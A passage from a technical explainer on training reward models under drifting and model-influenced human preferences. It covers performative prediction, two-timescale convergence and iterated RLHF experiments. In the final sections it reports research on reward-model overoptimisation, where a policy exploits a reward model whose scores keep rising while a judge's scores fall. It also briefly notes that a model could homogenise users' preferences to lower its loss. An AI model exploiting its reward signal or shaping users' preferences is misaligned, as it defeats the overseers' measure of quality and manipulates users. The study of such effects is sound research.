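where fₜ is the average loss at time t and θₜ∗ is its minimiser. The comparison is with a system that always has the best current parameters. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, relate the best achievable regret to a variation budget V, which limits the total change in the loss functions over T steps. If V grows more slowly than T, some method can bring the average regret per step down to zero. If V grows in proportion to T, no method can. For strongly convex losses and noisy gradients, the best possible regret grows like log T when the target is fixed and like √(VT) when it moves. With T = 1,000,000 and V = 1, and ignoring constants, these are about 14 and 1,000. Preferences that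 change at a steady rate therefore impose a permanent cost on every training method, although a good choice of step can reduce it.

### How fast do preferences change?

The largest recent measurement comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change. The average share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1%, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

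The voters' relative judgements were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner had a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. The trend is pooled across pairs, so changes in opposite directions on different pairs could cancel out. The share did fall during the first months of the study, when there were few votes.

Chen and colleagues attribute the harsher verdicts mainly to the voters. The trend was similar after controls for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, and it continued in the periods between changes to the website. It also appeared within the same voter, at 1.90 points a month, though the data identify voters only by network address. Voters who arrived later were harsher on their first recorded vote. However, the log contains no prompt text, so the controls may have missed some change in the prompts.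 The data also cannot show whether voters raised their standards or noticed more flaws.

If users' standards rise equally for both answers in a comparison, a standard reward model's target doesn't change, because its loss depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. But the same rise does affect a system that learns from absolute judgements, such as whether users accept a suggestion. Under Cursor Tab's simplified reward, the expected value of showing a suggestion is positive only if users accept it more than 25% of the time. If acceptance fell at the rate that Chen and colleagues measured for a different kind of judgement, a suggestion that users now accept 30% of the time would drop below that threshold in about three months.

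The measured trend also gives a sense of scale for the step size. Suppose a developer wants to track the share of "both are bad" votes for one pair. A single vote has a standard deviation of about 0.38. The best constant step then depends on how quickly votes arrive:

| Votes per month | Best step | Approximate memory, 1/a | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 500 votes, or half a month | 1.5 percentage points |
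| 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 50,000 votes, or a day and a half | 0.15 percentage points |

When users give more feedback, the best step per vote is smaller, but the estimate should draw on votes from a shorter period of time. A running average of all the votes would lag behind users' current preferences by about 10 points after a year at either voting rate.

Changes in individual answers are harder to interpret, because they can be either drift or noise. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked 404 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each participant completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons within about two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answers to these 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

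A tracking system should take smaller steps when people answer inconsistently because they are tired or nearly indifferent, and larger steps when they have changed their minds. Noise alone would make predictions less accurate, but it would not make them steadily worse over time. Keswani and colleagues found some evidence that preferences had really changed. They fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session, and the agreement between two sessions' models fell slightly as the time between them grew (rank correlation −0.12). For the least consistent group of participants, models trained on one session made more errors as time passed, significantly so for three of the four training sessions.

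Developers should not necessarily follow even a lasting change in preferences. Some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could reflect fatigue or a more settled view, and that researchers can't tell which from the choices alone. The study also covered only days, and its participants were laypeople responding to hypothetical cases, so it gives little indication of how moral preferences change over years.

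When developers ask for feedback can also matter. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reports that participants' immediate assessments of a language model's output often disagreed with their later reflections, after they had acted on it. A reward model trained on immediate ratings could predict those ratings perfectly and still fail to predict the later judgements. Changing the step size would not correct this, because the model would still be trained towards the immediate ratings.

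### Setting the step without knowing the drift

None of these studies measures how fast the best parameters of a reward model move, which is what the formula for a∗ requires. A developer could estimate drift by keeping some fixed items in the stream of feedback. Chen and colleagues tested this idea on 18 unchanged models, 17 of which appeared to have become significantly worse. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in standards from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that change from the model's own results. This reduced the average upward trend in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A developer could use the same reference items to correct absolute ratings and to estimate v. Fixed answers to fixed prompts would be a stricter reference than fixed models, because they would also hold the questions constant.

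The average speed of drift isn't enough to choose a step size if preferences change in jumps. Suppose a mean moves by 1 over 10,000 measurements, with s = 1. If it moves at a steady rate, the best constant step is about 0.0034. If it moves in a single jump, the best constant step is about 0.01, and the total squared error is about four times as large as in the steady case. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (Khodadadian, 2026) accounts for this difference by summing the squares of the target's movements. The sum is 1 for the single jump and 0.0001 for the same change in 10,000 equal movements.

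For linear mean fields, Khodadadian bounds the total squared error in terms of this sum, again with separate contributions from the starting point, the noise and the drift. Correlated feedback makes the noise more harmful. If the correlation between successive errors is 0.5 and halves with each further step, the step size that minimizes the bound falls by about 30% and the minimum doubles. For a one-dimensional target with Gaussian noise, and over a stated range of drift, no method can improve on the worst-case error of the best constant step by more than a fixed factor, even if it uses future observations. The proof leaves a factor of about 8,000 between the upper and lower bounds, so it establishes how the error scales but doesn't show that a constant step is close to optimal.

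Khodadadian also shows how to choose the step during the run. The method runs several copies of the estimator with steps 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and averages their predictions, giving more weight to copies with smaller past errors. It measures those errors by comparing each copy's prediction with a fresh observation of the target. If the targets and observations lie within a ball of radius R, the total squared error of the averaged prediction exceeds that of the best copy by at most 8R² times the natural logarithm of the number of copies. A run of a million steps needs 21 copies, so the bound is about 24R² in total, or 0.000024R² per step.

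The fresh observations must measure the target itself and be correct on average. When the target is a mean, every measurement qualifies. For a reward model, however, the target is a set of best parameters, and a comparison shows only which answer a person preferred. A developer could instead score each copy by its loss on new comparisons before training on them, but Khodadadian's theorem would not cover that version. Running 21 copies of a large reward model would also take a lot of compute, although copies that share a frozen language model and differ only in the final layer would need little more than a single model does.

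Other adaptive methods have different limits. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) proves that a method can achieve the best possible growth rate of dynamic regret, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing the variation budget. The result applies when the method observes the value of the loss but not its gradient, and the bound grows with the square of the number of parameters, so it is useless for a model with billions of them. *PEARL* (2026) proposes a learner that adapts to its own prediction errors, and tests it on simulated users. In one test, the preferences of 75% of the users gradually reversed over three rounds of training and then stayed fixed. Every method's average reward fell sharply during the reversal, including the adaptive learner's. An adaptive method can respond to errors only after observing them, so some lag remains even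 if it then chooses the right step size.

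## What happens when the deployed model changes its own training data?

When a deployed model influences the feedback it later trains on, each correction moves the target as well as the estimate, unlike with drift. Repeated training still converges if this influence is weak enough. If it is stronger, training can diverge whatever step sizes the developer chooses.

When a chatbot is updated, people compare answers written by the new version, so the update changes the data used for later training. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) adds that a model's outputs can change what users read and upload, and so change the preferences that guide later training. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such feedback in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.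 For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

### From the model to the data and back

The theory describes the feedback with a distribution map, D. When the developer deploys a model with parameters θ, new data come from the distribution D(θ). D depends only on θ, so users respond to θ in the same way whatever they saw before.

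The sensitivity of the map, ε (unrelated to the noise terms εₙ), limits how much the data distribution changes when the model's parameters change. For any two parameter vectors θ and θ′, the earth mover's distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε‖θ − θ′‖. This distance is the smallest average distance that data points must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If ε is 0, the model has no influence on the data and the classical theory applies.

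A model θ_PS is performatively stable if it minimises the average loss on D(θ_PS), the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining a stable model on fresh data gives the same model back.

Suppose θ is the typical length of a chatbot's answers, in hundreds of words, and each observation is the length one user prefers. Users get used to what they see, so deploying θ makes the average observation c + εθ. With c = 1 and ε = 0.5, users who see 100-word answers want 150 words on average, and users who see 150 words want 175. The stable length is c/(1 − ε) = 2, or 200 words.

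If the developer updates and redeploys after every observation, the mean field is

h(θ) = c + εθ − θ = c − (1 − ε)θ.

Each update multiplies the average deviation from the stable point by 1 − (1 − ε)aₙ. With aₙ = 1/n, the product of these factors over N updates is roughly N^(ε−1), times a constant that depends on ε. After 10,000 updates,

- with ε = 0.5, the deviation has shrunk to about 0.6% of its initial value, and
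- with ε = 1.5, it has grown about 113-fold.

In the second case, the fixed point is at −2, which is impossible for a length. A chatbot that started with 100-word answers would be writing answers of about 33,600 words after 10,000 updates. Real users' responses would stop being linear long before that.

Shrinking the steps slows this growth but doesn't stop it unless the steps have a finite sum. With ε = 1.5 and a constant step of 0.1, the deviation doubles about every 14 updates. With steps of 1/n, it grows like √n, so the total number of updates must quadruple for the deviation to double. With steps of 1/n², which have a finite sum, the deviation levels off at about twice its initial value.

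### The threshold for convergence

The general result uses two constants. The first, γ, is the strong convexity of the loss, which the earlier proof called m. The second, β, is its joint smoothness: the gradient changes at most β times as fast as the parameters, and at most β times as fast as the data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that if

ε < γ/β,

there is exactly one stable model, and repeated retraining converges to it. In the length example with squared-error loss, γ and β are both 1, so the threshold is ε = 1.

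If the deployed parameters are a distance r from the stable ones, the data differ from the stable model's data by at most εr, which changes the gradient by at most εβr. The loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, so this change in the gradient moves the minimum of the loss by at most εβr/γ. Each full retraining therefore multiplies the distance by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. If it is 0.9, the same reduction can take 66 rounds.

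Gradual updates behave similarly. Feedback can weaken the pull towards the stable point, at most from γ to γ − εβ. If each example is a fresh draw from D(θₙ), the noise still has mean zero given the past, so when feedback is weak enough that εβ < γ, the Robbins–Siegmund argument still works with γ − εβ in place of m. Cutler, Díaz and Drusvyatskiy (2022), in *Stochastic Approximation with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, used this argument to prove that the updates converge almost surely to the stable model under exactly the Robbins–Monro conditions.

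Feedback also increases the amount of data a developer needs. In the length example, the results of Cutler, Díaz and Drusvyatskiy imply that the average of n estimates has a variance of about s²/((1 − ε)²n), where s² is the variance of one observation. With ε = 0.9, the developer needs 100 times as many observations as without feedback to reach the same precision. They also proved that, in a worst-case sense, no other method does better when n is large. According to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), a developer who wants valid error bars has to estimate how strongly the data respond to the model, because an error in one round affects the data in the next.

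Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, showed that the threshold is sharp. In their counterexample, deploying θ always produces the observation z = 1 + εθ, and the loss is −βzθ + γθ²/2. One gradient step multiplies the deviation from the stable point by

1 + aₙ(εβ − γ).

If ε is above γ/β, this factor is greater than 1 for every positive step size, so every update moves the parameters further away. If ε equals γ/β, there is no stable point. The example has no noise, so larger batches would not help.

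If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, γ can be 0, and the factor becomes 1 + aₙεβ. This is greater than 1 for any positive ε, so gradient descent can fail to converge however weak the feedback is.

### What this means for a reward model

The Bradley–Terry loss of a linear reward model is not strongly convex unless the developer adds a penalty on large weights, as Farina and Perdomo (2026) note for logistic losses in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. For example, the loss on a single comparison has no curvature in directions where the two answers do not differ.

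Weak feedback can then have a large effect. Suppose 90% of users prefer answer A to answer B when the deployed model scores them equally. Without feedback, the best score difference d is about 2.2. Now suppose that a higher d makes the chatbot write more like A, and that users get used to this style, so each point of d raises the share who prefer A by 3 percentage points, up to 100%. The mean field is

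h(d) = (0.9 + 0.03d) − σ(d)

until the share reaches 100%. At d = 2.2, about 97% of users prefer A but the model predicts 90%, so d keeps rising. The share stays ahead of the prediction at every higher d too. There is no stable score difference to reach from d = 0, and d grows forever, though more and more slowly.

Adding a penalty of 0.02d² to the loss fixes this. It makes γ at least 0.04, and β is 1, so γ/β exceeds ε = 0.03 and the guarantee applies. Training now converges to a score difference of about 2.0. However, the penalty pulls the scores towards zero, and with a small penalty the guarantee covers only weak feedback. In a credit-scoring simulation by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, a penalised logistic loss had γ = 0.054 and β = 4.72, so the threshold γ/β was about 0.011.

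Later work, including that of Cutler, Díaz and Drusvyatskiy, weakens the requirement somewhat by assuming strong convexity only for the average loss. A linear reward model with bounded weights and varied enough comparisons could meet this requirement without a penalty. The developer would still need to know that the comparisons will remain varied enough under every model that training might produce. None of these results covers a full neural network, whose loss is not convex.

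In iterated RLHF, the sensitivity may not be finite. Wolf and colleagues point out that a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy trained on it, and therefore the answers people compare. A stronger KL penalty makes the loop less sensitive. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write A or B. With a KL weight of 0.1, raising A's score advantage over B from 0 to 0.05 raises the ideal policy's probability of writing A from 50% to 62%. With a weight of 0.01, the same change raises it to 99%. However, a stronger penalty also limits how much the policy can improve its reward.

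### Stable models and best models

A stable model is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, but another model might do better on the data that it would produce if deployed instead. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it produces, and the performatively optimal model is the one that minimises this risk. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains that optimality is harder to verify than stability. A developer can check stability with one model's data, but checking optimality requires knowing how every other model would perform after deployment.

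The stable and optimal models are the same in the length example but differ in an example by Perdomo and colleagues, in which a feature X is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The model predicts an event's probability as ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + (μ + εθ)X. With squared-error loss, the stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). For μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, these are 0.14 and 0.25.

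When X = 1, the stable model predicts 64%, and the event happens 64% of the time. The best model predicts 75%, but the event happens only 67.5% of the time. Its average loss is still lower (0.225 instead of 0.230) because deploying it makes the outcomes more predictable. A reward model could similarly lower its performative risk by making users' preferences more uniform, which a developer might not want.

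Stable models can also be much worse than the best. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a case in which retraining converges to the worst possible model. Suppose the loss is −θz + θ²/2, deployment produces z = 0.8θ, and θ is restricted to values between −1 and 1. Retraining converges because ε = 0.8 is below the threshold, which is again 1. Each round multiplies θ by 0.8, so θ approaches 0. But the performative risk is −0.3θ², which is highest at 0 and lowest at −1 and 1. In this family of examples, the stable model is the worst one whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that stable and optimal parameters are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the data. Miller and colleagues note that L is often too large for this bound to be useful.

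Policy gradient training, which Cursor uses for Tab, accounts for how θ affects which suggestions users see, but not for how θ affects users' habits. If programmers gradually become more willing to accept suggestions because Tab makes good ones, the update takes their new behaviour as given, just as ordinary retraining does.

### Deploying after every update or after many

In the length example, the developer deploys every update. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this greedy deployment and compare it with lazy deployment, in which the developer makes many updates on data from one deployed version before releasing the next. With enough updates between releases, lazy deployment approximates full retraining.

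The table shows the share of the initial deviation that remains in the length example, ignoring noise. A negative ε means users react against what they see, for instance by asking for shorter answers when answers get longer.

| ε | Greedy: 10,000 updates with steps of 1/n | Lazy: 10 full retrainings |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | almost 0 | 58 times the initial deviation |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 37% | 35% |
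| 1.5 | 113 times the initial deviation | 58 times the initial deviation |

At ε = 0.9, ten retrainings achieve about as much as 10,000 greedy updates. Larger steps of about 10/n could speed up the greedy updates, but the developer would have to know ε to choose them.

At ε = −1.5, lazy deployment overshoots the stable point by more each round, while greedy deployment converges easily because the users' reaction adds to the pull towards that point. The sensitivity has a magnitude of 1.5 in both cases, which is above the threshold. Convergence is guaranteed below the threshold, but a system above it can still converge.

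If n counts rounds, the greedy column also applies to a developer who retrains on all the data so far, with an equal batch from each round. Keeping old data slows convergence at ε = 0.5, because those data reflect earlier versions of the model, but it prevents the overshooting at ε = −1.5. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves more generally that retraining methods that use data from earlier deployments converge for a broader class of problems than methods that use only the latest data.

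Below the threshold, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved convergence rates for both schedules:

- With greedy deployment and suitable steps, the expected squared distance from the stable model after k updates is of the order of 1/k.
- With lazy deployment, if the number of examples collected before the next release grows like k^α, the expected squared distance after k releases is of the order of nearly 1/k^α, for any positive α.

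Ignoring constants, greedy deployment needs 10,000 examples and 10,000 releases to reach a squared distance of 0.0001. Lazy deployment with α = 4 needs about 100,000 examples but only 10 releases. Lazy deployment therefore suits a company with plenty of feedback and expensive releases. Cursor Tab releases new models often, so it is closer to greedy deployment with very large batches.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found in simulations that greedy deployment did better when feedback was weak and lazy deployment did better when it was strong. Their first experiment estimated the mean of a normal distribution that shifted with the deployed estimate, as in the length example. Their second simulated a bank whose applicants changed some of their financial details in response to its model. Greedy deployment did better with ε = 0.001, well below the threshold of 0.011. With ε = 100, nearly 9,000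 times the threshold, lazy deployment did far better and still approached a stable model, so the threshold can be very conservative. Because both experiments simulated the responses, they do not measure how sensitive real users are.

### When no single model is stable

With some kinds of feedback, no model is stable. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than ½, and 0 otherwise. If the model is repeatedly retrained on the latest data, its prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Outcomes can change suddenly like this when an institution acts on a cut-off. For example, a school might give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below a certain level.

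Retraining on all the data so far behaves better in this example. If a prediction of exactly ½ also leads to the outcome 1, the predictions can run 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, ½ and so on, converging to ½. But ½ is not stable, because a developer who deployed it permanently would see only 1s.

Farina and Perdomo resolve this puzzle by asking for a stable mixture of models instead of a single stable model. The developer answers each request with a past version picked at random. The mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. An algorithm has no regret if its average loss over a run is eventually almost as low as that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Farina and Perdomo prove that the versions from any such algorithm form a nearly stable mixture, whatever the distribution map. They also cite a proof that, above the threshold, finding a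 single stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game.

For convex losses, greedy gradient descent qualifies if the developer keeps the parameters within fixed limits and uses steps proportional to 1/√n. These steps fail the second Robbins–Monro condition. As an example, a linear reward model might have feature differences of length at most 1 and weights kept within a ball of radius 5. After a million updates, each deployed in turn, the mixture's expected loss is at most 0.015 higher than that of the best single model on the same data. For comparison, a model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69.

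This guarantee doesn't require strong convexity and holds for any sensitivity, but it does little to show that the outcome is desirable. In the length example with ε = 1.5, if answers are limited to 1,000 words, their length rises until it reaches the limit. Users then want 1,600 words on average. The best permitted answer to that demand is 1,000 words, so the model is stable, but only because the limit has stopped the growth.

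### Feedback and drift together

Users' preferences can respond to a model and drift for outside reasons at the same time. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two by assuming that the data in round t come from the mixture

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ.

D(θ) depends on the model, Pₜ changes for outside reasons, and αₜ is the share of the data that comes from Pₜ. The stable model now changes over time, so convergence to a fixed point is no longer the right goal. Lee and Zrnic instead measure stability regret, which takes the deployed model's performative risk minus that of the currently stable model in each round and sums these differences. The regret can be negative because the stable model does not always have the lowest performative risk.

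The outside data dilute the feedback. If αₜ is always at least α, full retraining can tolerate any sensitivity below

γ/((1 − α)β).

For example, if half of the data come from people who never see the chatbot, the threshold doubles. In the length example with ε = 1.5, the effective sensitivity falls to 0.75, and training converges if the data from those people stay fixed. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, also assumes that the model influences only part of the target, and that the rest, such as an item's intrinsic quality, stays the same. He uses this assumption to analyse retraining when the model's influence is strong, including language models trained on model-generated text.

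If the outside half drifts, however, feedback amplifies the drift. Suppose its average rises by v between observations and the developer uses a small constant step a. Without feedback, the target would move by 0.5v each time and the estimate would lag by 0.5v/a. With ε = 1.5, the stable point moves by 2v each time and the pull towards it is only a quarter as strong, so the lag is 8v/a, which is 16 times as large as without feedback.

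Lee and Zrnic's bound for full retraining has the same two effects. The stability regret is at most a constant times the initial distance plus the total movement of the stable point, and both the constant and the movement can grow as the effective sensitivity approaches the threshold. The bound allows a fixed average regret per round under steady drift, but the average tends to zero if the drift dies out.

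For lazy deployment, the bound has an extra sampling-noise term that shrinks as the developer collects more data between releases. The bound for greedy deployment with steps of order 1/t is much weaker. It guarantees that average regret tends to zero only if the stable point's movements shrink faster than 1/t. Lee and Zrnic leave open whether this gap is fundamental, but steps of order 1/t fall behind a steadily drifting target even without feedback.

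Lee and Zrnic simulated credit applicants, some of whom changed their details in response to the model. When the other applicants stayed the same from round to round, regret was lower if their share of the data remained large, but when they changed at random each round, regret was lower if their share shrank quickly. Data from people who don't use a product can therefore stabilize its training, provided that their preferences are not changing quickly.

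Lee and Zrnic also analyse methods that aim for the best model instead of the stable one. One method deploys slightly different versions to two halves of the population, compares their losses, and moves the parameters towards the better version. Unlike ordinary retraining, this accounts for how users respond to the change. But when the performative risk is convex, the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the method is practical only for adjusting a few settings, such as the typical length of an answer.

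## What happens when the reward model and the policy are retrained in turn?

In iterated RLHF, the reward model learns from comparisons of the policy's answers, and the policy learns from the reward model's scores. Convergence theory covers two such learners if one adapts much faster than the other and each has a single target, but real training loops don't meet these conditions. In small experiments, repeated rounds of retraining made the reward model harder to exploit, especially when it trained on all the old comparisons, but some exploitation remained.

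### Fast and slow learners

Write φ for the reward model's parameters and θ for the policy's. If both learners update at every step, then

φₙ₊₁ = φₙ + bₙ (g(θₙ, φₙ) + noise),

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ + aₙ (f(θₙ, φₙ) + noise).

Each mean field now depends on the parameters of both the reward model and the policy. Two-timescale stochastic approximation, which Vivek Borkar introduced in 1997, uses two step-size sequences whose ratio aₙ/bₙ tends to zero. Here aₙ is the policy's step size and bₙ is the reward model's. For example, aₙ = n^(−0.9) and bₙ = n^(−0.6) both meet the Robbins–Monro conditions, and their ratio is n^(−0.3). With these choices, the policy's step is about 13% of the reward model's after a thousand corrections and 1.6% after a million.

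This works for the same reason as it does for drift. For any fixed policy θ, let λ(θ) be the reward model's target. When the policy changes, this target moves by an amount proportional to aₙ, and the reward model lags behind it by roughly that movement divided by bₙ. The lag therefore shrinks in proportion to aₙ/bₙ. In the long run, the reward model is always almost fully trained for the current policy, and the policy follows the mean field f(θ, λ(θ)).

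Some pairs of learners are stable only if their speeds differ. Vidyasagar (2026), in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, gives the example of actor-critic methods, in which a critic learns to predict the rewards of a policy, the actor. A simpler example has one parameter for each learner. Let θ be the difference between the length of a chatbot's answers and the length users want, and let φ be the penalty that the reward model has learned to apply. Suppose the mean fields are

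f = 2θ − 3φ and g = θ − φ.

Without a penalty, the error in length would grow. Once the penalty has caught up with the error, so that φ = θ, the policy's mean field is −θ and the error shrinks. But if both learners use the same small steps, the penalty lags too far behind the error, and the answers swing between too long and too short by growing amounts. Shrinking both step sizes together does not stop this if the steps still sum to infinity. The swings die out only if the reward model's step is more than twice the policy's. With step sizes of n^(−0.6) for the reward model and n^(−0.9) for the policy, this holds after the tenth correction.

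Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove almost-sure convergence for both learners. Their main conditions are:

- Both step sizes decrease gradually to zero and have infinite sums, and their ratio tends to zero. Any two different exponents above 0.5 and up to 1 will do.
- For each fixed θ, the fast learner's mean field leads to one target λ(θ) from every starting point, and this target moves at most in proportion to the change in θ.
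- With the fast learner at its target, the slow learner's mean field also leads to one target from every starting point.
- The corrections change at most in proportion to the parameters, including when the parameters are very large.

Borkar's original theorem assumed independent noise and parameters that stay bounded. Mahadevan and colleagues allow the noise to come from a Markov chain, and they prove that the parameters stay bounded. The main step in their proof bounds the size of the fast parameters by C(1 + M), where C is a constant and M is the largest size the slow parameters have reached so far. They argue that an earlier proof of the same result was wrong because it inferred that each run stays bounded from a bound on the expected square. The example above of noise with rare shocks of size √n shows why this inference fails.

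Markovian noise could represent successive requests from the same user, which tend to be alike. However, the theorem's Markov chain does not depend on the parameters, whereas a policy's answers do. Mahadevan and colleagues apply their result to a method that predicts future rewards with a linear model, and leave actor-critic methods, which are closer to RLHF, to future work.

Vidyasagar also proves boundedness, using the Robbins–Siegmund theorem, and allows some kinds of noise with a nonzero average or growing variance. This approach doesn't work well when the equations have several solutions, as they usually do for neural networks.

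Dalal, Szörényi and Thoppe (2019) show in *A Tale of Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning with the Tightest Finite-Time Bound* that, for linear mean fields, each learner eventually converges at a rate set by its own step size. With the example exponents, the fast learner's error shrinks roughly as n^(−0.3) and the slow learner's as n^(−0.45). After a million corrections, ignoring constants and logarithms, the errors are 0.016 and 0.002, so the fast learner remains noisier. On convergence rates alone, Dalal and colleagues would choose a single timescale with steps close to 1/n. But a pair like the one above can't use a single timescale, because it diverges unless the reward model moves faster.

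### Which learner is fast in iterated RLHF?

Theoretical work usually treats the reward model as the fast learner. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) describe the policy as the leader and the reward model as the follower, assuming that developers train the reward model close to convergence between policy updates. Mahadevan and colleagues similarly compare a two-timescale method to a nested loop with the fast learner in the inner loop.

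In practice, the policy can change a lot before the reward model is retrained. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, fitting a reward model to 1,000 comparisons took about 156 gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. The policy's learning rate was at least ten times smaller, but it then took 6,000 steps against the frozen reward model, nearly 40 times as many.

A developer could match the theory more closely by retraining the reward model after every few policy steps, but would then need fresh comparisons much more often.

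### Four rounds with a fixed judge

Wolf and colleagues tested how much a developer should carry over from one round to the next. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. They used a 7-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds and tested the policies on 2,000 unseen instructions.

The experiments tested for overoptimisation, in which the policy's score from the trained reward model keeps rising while its score from the judge stalls or falls. In the first round, the average score from the judge became negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at such divergences with every method of combining the data, provided the policy restarted from the original model each round.

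The table gives the main comparisons.

| What to carry over | Options | Results by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | The newest batch; an equal sample from every round, with the total size fixed; all batches | Using all batches was best, most clearly at KL divergences of 50–200. Sampling was slightly better than using only the newest batch. |
| Reward models | The newest model; the average or lowest score from all the models; one model with averaged weights | With 70 million parameters, no combination clearly beat the newest model. With 160 million, using the average or lowest score came close to pooling all the data. |
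| The policy's starting point | The original fine-tuned model; the previous round's policy; a point between the previous starting point and the policy trained from it | The original model was the most reliable. Starting from the previous policy was the worst. |

When the reward model was trained on all the data and each round's policy started from the original model, the gap between the reward model's scores and the judge's narrowed from round to round. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained with every design. In every round, the distributions of the two models' scores also moved apart again once the policy was far from its starting point, which the average scores did not fully show. Four rounds are too few to show whether the remaining gap would close.

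The three starting points for the policy correspond to three step sizes. Wolf and colleagues define the interpolated start by

new start = old start + η (trained policy − old start),

where η is between 0 and 1. With η = 0, the policy restarts from the original model every time. With η = 1, it continues from the previous policy. When it did so, the judge's average score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, because the policy could not recover from earlier overoptimisation. Intermediate values of η gave steady improvement on average, but did not rescue the worst runs. Restarting from the original model prevents damage from accumulating, but also discards whatever the policy has usefully learned. A schedule in which η shrinks from round to round would make the starting point a slow learner in the sense of the theory. In Wolf and colleagues' formula, η is constant.

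Wolf and colleagues argue that the policy step generally breaks the sensitivity condition of Perdomo and colleagues, for the reason given earlier. The KL weight in their experiment was only 0.0001. With that weight, in the earlier example of two equally likely answers, the ideal policy would write the better answer 99% of the time if its score were just 0.0005 higher. When the scores are nearly equal, the probability changes 2,500 times as fast as the score difference. That rate is finite but far too high for the convergence guarantee to be useful. The policy may have stayed near its starting point more because training was limited to 6,000 steps than because of the KL penalty.

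### Pooling as a smaller step

For an average, pooling equal batches from k rounds amounts to a step of size 1/k, just as in the running average, and using only the newest batch amounts to a step of size 1. For a reward model, the correspondence is approximate. Let ℓₖ be the average loss on the k-th batch and Lₖ the average loss on all k batches. Then

Lₖ = (1 − 1/k) Lₖ₋₁ + (1/k) ℓₖ.

If the old parameters φₖ₋₁ minimise Lₖ₋₁, the gradient of Lₖ at that point is ∇ℓₖ/k. To a first approximation, the new minimum is at

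φₖ ≈ φₖ₋₁ − (1/k) H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(φₖ₋₁),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of Lₖ. Pooling again produces a step of size 1/k, in a direction adjusted for curvature. For a neural network, the approximation holds only if training finds a minimum near the old one. Wolf and colleagues restarted from the same base model in each round, with a randomly initialised final layer, and made a fixed number of passes through the data. Their reward models might have ended up near different minima, or stopped before reaching one. Pooling does not average out the variation that comes from random initialisation.

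Their sampling method helps separate two effects of pooling. With batches of B measurements of a fixed mean, each with variance s², the options compare as follows.

| Data in round k | Weight of the newest batch | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Newest batch only | 1 | s²/B |
| Equal sample from all rounds, B measurements in total | 1/k | s²/B |
| All batches | 1/k | s²/(kB) |

Sampling gives older rounds the same weight as pooling does, but doesn't reduce the variance. In the experiment, sampling was only slightly better than using the newest batch alone, while pooling was clearly better, so most of pooling's benefit seems to have come from more data, not from giving the newest round less weight. Longer training may also have contributed, because five passes through four batches take four times as many steps as five passes through one.

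Old data can also make the loop more stable. Under the assumptions of Khorsandi and colleagues, retraining on an equal mixture of data from the last two rounds is guaranteed to converge for feedback strengths up to about 1.155, compared with 1 for the newest round alone. They also proved convergence for averages over more rounds, but the two-round guarantee covers the widest range of feedback strengths so far.

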